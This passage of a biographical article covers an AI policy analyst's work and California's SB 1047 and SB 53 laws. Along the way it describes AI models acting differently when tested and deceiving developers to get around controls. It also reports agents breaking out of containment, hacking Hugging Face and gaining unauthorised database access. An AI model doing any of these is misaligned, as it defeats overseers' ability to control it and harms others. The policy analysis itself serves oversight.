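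### Steering, testing and agents

CSET lists several other explainers among his publications, including *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, from March 2024, which covers what happens after a model has learned to predict text. At that stage, a model may continue a question instead of answering it. Asked for the capital of France, an early version of GPT-3 might add "(2 points)", as though completing an exam paper. Developers correct this with fine-tuning, a second, smaller round of training. They may give the model examples of good answers, or use a reward model trained on people's preferences, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Some developers have another AI system supply the preferences, which is cheaper.

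The explainer warns that fine-tuning mostly stops a model from displaying harmful abilities without removing them. Users can sometimes trick the model into displaying them, and anyone who can retrain the model can undo the fine-tuning. A policymaker who sees a chatbot refuse a dangerous request therefore learns little about what the underlying model can do.

Woodside and Toner wrote the next part of CSET's series, *Multimodality, Tool Use, and Autonomous Agents*. It explains how a language model can process images and audio, write code and operate other software with fairly little adaptation.

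CSET's *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?* describes the main kinds of test, from fixed lists of exam questions to "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It also covers what can go wrong. Developers train models to do well on famous tests, as teachers teach to an exam. Test questions can also leak into the training data. Test authors try to prevent this by putting a random string of text, called a canary, next to their questions so that developers can find and delete documents containing it. A future model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and a developer might even encourage this if regulation depended on the results. The explainer compares this to Volkswagen's emissions cheating, as the 2023 paper on catastrophic risks had done, but the comparison fits better here because the developer, like Volkswagen, is the one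 cheating.

In May 2024, the month he left, Woodside helped organise a CSET workshop on AI agents with Toner, John Bansemer, Kyle Crichton and Matt Burtell, his co-author on *Artificial Influence*. The workshop report, *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), came out in October. It has 18 authors, including Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, Chris Painter of the testing organisation METR, Kathleen Fisher of the Pentagon research agency DARPA, and the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Noam Kolt, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Rebecca Crootof and Anat Lior. No breakdown of their contributions exists.

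Toner and colleagues described systems as more or less "agentic" rather than drawing a line between agents and other software. They considered a system more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans for itself, and the more it acts directly instead of advising a person. By this measure, a system that carries out a whole intrusion alone is much more agentic than a chatbot that gives a hacker tips.

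During the workshop, participants asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. The report explains such failures with the same arithmetic as the emergence debate, since an agent that can fail at any step is less likely to finish a longer task. At 95% reliability per step, it would complete a 20-step task only about 36% of the time, compared with about 90% at 99.5% reliability. Modest gains in reliability can therefore make a useless agent useful fairly quickly, and agents have improved enormously since 2024.

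The report cautiously suggests better measurement of agents, technical controls, and work on how existing law applies to agents. It notes that these aims can conflict. For example, a system that lets regulators see everything an agent does also exposes the user's private business. On the legal side, many offences and contracts depend on a person's state of mind, and it's unclear what should replace that when software acts on someone's behalf.

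### The case for a reporting law

In a February 2024 article for CSET (2024), Woodside argued that if nobody can reliably predict what the next model will do, governments depend on the test results of the companies that build it. The article is his clearest policy statement from the fellowship.

President Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to tell the government about their training plans, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected the models from theft. The term meant models that could pose serious dangers, for example by helping to design biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or evading human control. Until officials wrote a better definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure that SB 53 later adopted. Owners of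 very large computing clusters also had to report them.

Experts disagreed sharply about whether severe risks were near, and Woodside presented the duty as a hedge. It would give the government an early warning if the risks materialised, and companies would lose little if they didn't, since they would only be reporting tests they were probably already running. The duty applied only to models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so it would not burden small companies.

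But the order was a weak foundation. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising the defence industry. Perhaps for that reason, it was unclear whether companies had to test their models or only had to report any tests they chose to run. A later president could also cancel the order. Woodside wanted Congress to put the duty into a statute, set up an office to read the reports, and decide how the government would choose which tests to require and for which models.

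He also wanted the government to be able to act on a warning. Congress could require a company to give the people who defend critical infrastructure first access to a model with advanced hacking skills, roughly as Anthropic did voluntarily with Mythos in 2026. It could also give the government power, perhaps for a limited time, to halt the development or release of a dangerous system.

These additions weaken his argument about cost. Reporting the results of existing tests is cheap, but compulsory tests and letting the government stop a product are not, and they require the government to judge correctly which models are dangerous. They have to be justified by the size of the risk, and he said himself that experts disagreed about that.

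Republicans and business groups objected to the order on other grounds. They argued that a law meant for national emergencies didn't authorise routine demands on software companies, and that the demands would slow American developers down. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it. Congress had passed no statute requiring reports, so the federal duty lapsed, as Woodside had warned it could.

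In April 2024 he also co-wrote, with nine others, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that developers should report safety-critical information to other companies and civil society as well as to government. Two of the ten worked at Google DeepMind, a developer that would have had to report.

Congress has been slow to take up the idea. In August 2026, Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* described lawmakers as still divided over whether states should be able to regulate AI at all. One federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, resembles what Woodside had asked for. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, it combines transparency rules, independent audits and incident reports with an emergency power. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomes the bill's mechanism for halting a release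 but objects that the bill leaves the first decision about a high-risk model to the company that wants to sell it.

### Policy analyst at the Center for AI Safety

Woodside also worked as a policy analyst at the Center for AI Safety before co-founding the Secure AI Project, though the exact dates are undocumented. He is listed on one wiki as the centre's policy director, but his own biography does not support that title. Nick Beckstead was the centre's policy lead before he too helped found the Secure AI Project.

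The post matters to his later career because the centre's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, the California bill that came before SB 53. The other two were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, was its public spokesman on the bill, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, interviewed him about it in August 2024. There is no public record of Woodside helping to draft SB 1047, testifying for it or negotiating over it. He was still a fellow at Georgetown for most or all of the bill's first passage through the state Senate. He may well have worked on it afterwards, but the Action Fund's sponsorship isn't evidence that he did.

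### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. He said it drew heavily on Biden's executive order, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. But the bill went much further than the order's reporting duty. The March version would have required developers of powerful models, and the companies that rented them computing power, to put safeguards in place against critical harms, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). A new state body would have overseen them. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office, lists the harms as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; chemical, nuclear or biological weapons; and automated crime.

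The first version also required developers to make a "positive safety determination" that a model "lacks hazardous capabilities" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). This would have been very hard to do honestly because, as Woodside wrote in his explainer that April, tests can reveal an ability but can rarely prove that a model lacks one. The final bill instead required developers to take reasonable care. They would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents to the state. The attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

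Andrews reported in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* that the bill applied to companies that spent $100 million training a model or $10 million modifying one. The second threshold mattered to developers who let anyone download their models and feared being blamed for what strangers did with them, because someone who spent $10 million modifying a model would have taken over responsibility for the result.

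The bill still faced heavy opposition. Industry groups said it would stifle innovation. OpenAI, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from Silicon Valley, also opposed it. Lofgren thought it focused on hypothetical disasters rather than harms AI was already causing. A reply to her, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), argued that innovation and safety were complementary.

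Three leading AI researchers and a law professor supported SB 1047 in the 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, calling it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They stressed that it had no licensing regime and that nobody would need a government agency's permission to train a model. Elon Musk also backed the bill, and Anthropic gave it qualified approval. Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, cites Anthropic's view that the benefits probably outweighed the costs in his blog post *In Support of SB 1047*. The Center for AI Policy put support among Californians at 77% in *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom’s Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill*, but the group was campaigning for the bill, and answers to such polls depend heavily on how the question describes the bill.

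Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, reports that the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. On 15 August Wiener made large changes on industry advice, dropping the proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury. The Assembly passed the new version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then approved it 30 to 9. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, note that Congress had never managed to pass a bipartisan AI safety bill of this kind, and that the fight exposed deep divisions among AI experts.

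Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main reason was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so "could give the public a false sense of security". He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a company was using its model for anything risky. He is right that cost is a crude measure of danger, and it becomes a worse one as training gets cheaper, but that is a strange reason to leave the largest models without such rules. A bill that also covered smaller models would have burdened many more companies, and Woodside had defended the order's high threshold for that reason.

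Newsom then asked a group of researchers to recommend a better approach. According to Lima-Strong, the group's final report in June 2025 called for "targeted interventions", and Wiener revised SB 53, his narrower successor to the vetoed bill, to match the report more closely.

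## The Secure AI Project and California's SB 53, 2025 to 2026

Woodside is a co-founder and the senior policy advisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that develops and promotes policies to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. Its chief executive is Nick Beckstead, another co-founder, who trained as a philosopher, joined the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2014 and later ran the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Accounts differ on when the project was founded, but Beckstead still described its founding as recent in February 2025, and by April the project was sponsoring a bill.

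Woodside had already worked on SB 1047. The Precision-Guided Podcast's *Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with him and fellow campaigner Sunny Gandhi, introduced him as a policy analyst at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The two discussed meeting with legislators and industry experts and amending the bill in response to feedback. How much Woodside influenced the text is undocumented. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's spokesman on SB 1047, moved to Encode, another sponsor of the bill. So several of the people behind SB 53 had already seen the governor veto SB 1047, which was stricter.

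### How the bill became law

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. When it reached the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill only protected whistleblowers at AI companies and set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Its sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The Senate passed this version 37 to 0 on 28 May.

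Governor Newsom's working group published its final report on 17 June. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, under the motto "trust, but verify", but endorsed no bill. About two weeks later the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from President Trump's budget bill a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. On 9 July, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener announced that SB 53 would also require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the attorney general.

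Wiener narrowed the bill again on 5 September, a week before the final votes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes and attributes them to opponents' concerns. These were the main ones:

| | Before 5 September | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
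| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Changing who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on a state department's advice |
| Contractors who blow the whistle | Protected | Not protected |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, blames lobbying by the technology industry. One frontier developer, Anthropic, supported the bill. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly passed it 59 to 7 on 12 September and the Senate agreed 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

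Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it covered only the largest models. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test, so his objection applies to it at least as strongly. The two bills differ mainly in how much they require of companies.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The threshold for such a model is 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

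A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
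- evade the control of its developer or user.

Risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form don't count, nor do risks from the federal government's lawful activities. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The "single incident" rule also excludes slow harms that the 2023 paper Woodside co-wrote had included, such as a gradual handover of power to machines.

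Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft, whether it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The state sets no minimum standard for these practices, but a developer must follow its published framework. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

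Large developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it.

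Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. Two of the four kinds of incident, theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its parameters) and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or is hurt. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth is deception by a model against its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Wiener's release *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* gives the example of a developer that catches a model lying, during routine testing, about how well its safeguards work.

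The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger even if the company has broken no law. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

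The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the leading developers. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident faces no fine under it. The law creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes.

### The case for disclosure

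Woodside's one substantial public statement on the bill appeared in the July 2025 press release from Encode AI (2025). He argued that the working group's report showed a growing consensus on openness about safety practices. He also argued that SB 53 would give "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems secure", though not that it would make those systems secure.

The Secure AI Project and allied groups made the longer case in a letter quoted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). They matched the bill's main parts to the working group's recommendations and argued that companies were managing severe risks with no duty to tell the public how. They added that the bill would cost large companies little beyond what they already did voluntarily and small ones nothing. They also praised the attorney general's power to update which developers the bill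 covers, but the September amendments had removed that power by the time the analysis appeared.

Companies already publish frameworks voluntarily, but the legislature found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Anthropic argued in its letter of support that competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that a common legal duty would remove that temptation. This is a sound reason to make the practice law, though the law protects only the practices that companies choose to write down.

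SB 53 includes roughly half of what Woodside had wanted from Congress in early 2024. It makes reporting a legal duty and names an office to read the reports, but it doesn't let the government choose which tests a company must run or give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model.

No source documents whether he regards these as the next steps for California. In 2026 he discussed SB 53 on the podcast The Intelligence Horizon, in an episode titled *What SB 53 Actually Does and What Comes Next in AI Policy*, which introduced him as a lead advocate for the law. The episode notes list a comparison with SB 1047 and his preferred next steps as topics, but don't include what he said about them.

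### Too weak, or too much

Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law. It points out that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A company could publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing, or drop an awkward promise by publishing a new version. The law also doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use.

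The group quotes Newsom's verdict that the law "does a little, not enough" and links to an October 2025 X post by Woodside, apparently as the source of the quote. The link is not evidence that Woodside shares the group's criticisms.

These criticisms describe the statute accurately. The attorney general can enforce the ban on materially false statements, but only after someone discovers that a statement is false. The state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and told legislators that it couldn't do the work without new money. The working group itself had stressed independent evaluation, but the legislature cut the audits, so the law still relies on developers' honesty without much of the means to check it.

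The whistleblower rules have a similar gap. In a second article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell describes how late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The rules don't protect contractors hired to find a model's flaws by attacking it, or engineers outside the safety teams who notice a danger that breaks no law. Employees who don't qualify can still report illegal conduct under California's general labour law, which now covers more because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework.

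The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations also criticized the bill. They argued in a joint letter that the state should regulate risky models rather than large companies, since a small firm can build a powerful model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done. Their argument had support from the working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. The legislature conceded in the text of SB 53 that smaller companies' models may need regulating later.

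The same groups called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error, asked for 60 days to correct mistakes, and complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. The law has no grace period for corrections, but it lets a developer file an incomplete report and amend it afterwards. Fines depend on how serious the violation is.

In the comments on a forum post, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader worried that a penalty for misleading statements about catastrophic risk would lead companies to avoid the subject. The post's author replied that companies can't stay silent, because the law requires them to publish frameworks and risk assessments, and that it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The reader accepted this but noted that companies could still avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts, which no law requires. The reader is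 probably right, and this could matter because executives have often been franker in interviews than in formal documents.

### The first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 but did not cover the first big case that followed, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials concluded the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

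This could happen because, under the definitions, a break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage can qualify only under the deception category, and only if the model deceived its own developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The September amendments had limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, though it isn't clear that the July wording would have covered this incident.

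This is a serious gap. Woodside argued in 2024 that reporting would give the government early warnings, and an AI system that escapes and attacks another company without hurting anyone is a good example of one. Wiener told Pho's outlet, Mission Local, that Newsom should have signed the original bill. Nobody can know whether SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement would have prevented the break-in, but they would have given the state more to act on than a threshold OpenAI hadn't crossed.

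Newsom moved towards the stricter approach on 18 September 2026. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that the governor ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations by 16 November on compulsory independent verification, auditors stationed inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. He also told them to speed up work on two new audit laws, neither of which requires developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 provides for state-approved auditors, whom developers may hire and whose audits they can cite as relevant evidence if they are later sued. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029.

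The most detailed review so far is *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53. They argue that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait, so the state should first make companies produce evidence. They note that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure it hears about enough serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

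Some of the reviewers have ties to their subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the governor's working group and has since joined Anthropic, and another member of the writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Their call for stronger reporting is more persuasive because they had reason to defend the law as it stands.

Outsiders still have little evidence of how well SB 53 works. Incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office's first anonymised summary of incidents isn't due until 2027. The Department of Technology must first advise on whether to change the thresholds by 1 January 2027.

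### Other states and Congress

When Newsom signed SB 53, he described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The version of New York's RAISE Act awaiting the governor's decision in September 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences.

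In Illinois, the Secure AI Project, represented by Scott Wisor, supported the independent audits in SB 315, a requirement that California's legislature had cut from SB 53. This suggests that the project regarded disclosure as a first stage, though it doesn't establish Woodside's own position.

Opponents of state regulation argue that companies shouldn't have to follow different rules in each state. Anthropic partly agreed, writing that it would prefer a federal law to a patchwork of state laws but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Governor Newsom's office gave a similar reason in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), citing the federal government's failure to pass a comprehensive law.

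In 2025, Congress considered blocking state AI legislation for ten years through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Encode organised open letters against the proposal from more than 150 organisations. After Congress dropped it, President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Moses lists California's among the task force's targets. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges.

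SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. California would therefore lose little under a strong federal law, but a ban on state rules alone would remove the duty to disclose without replacing it.
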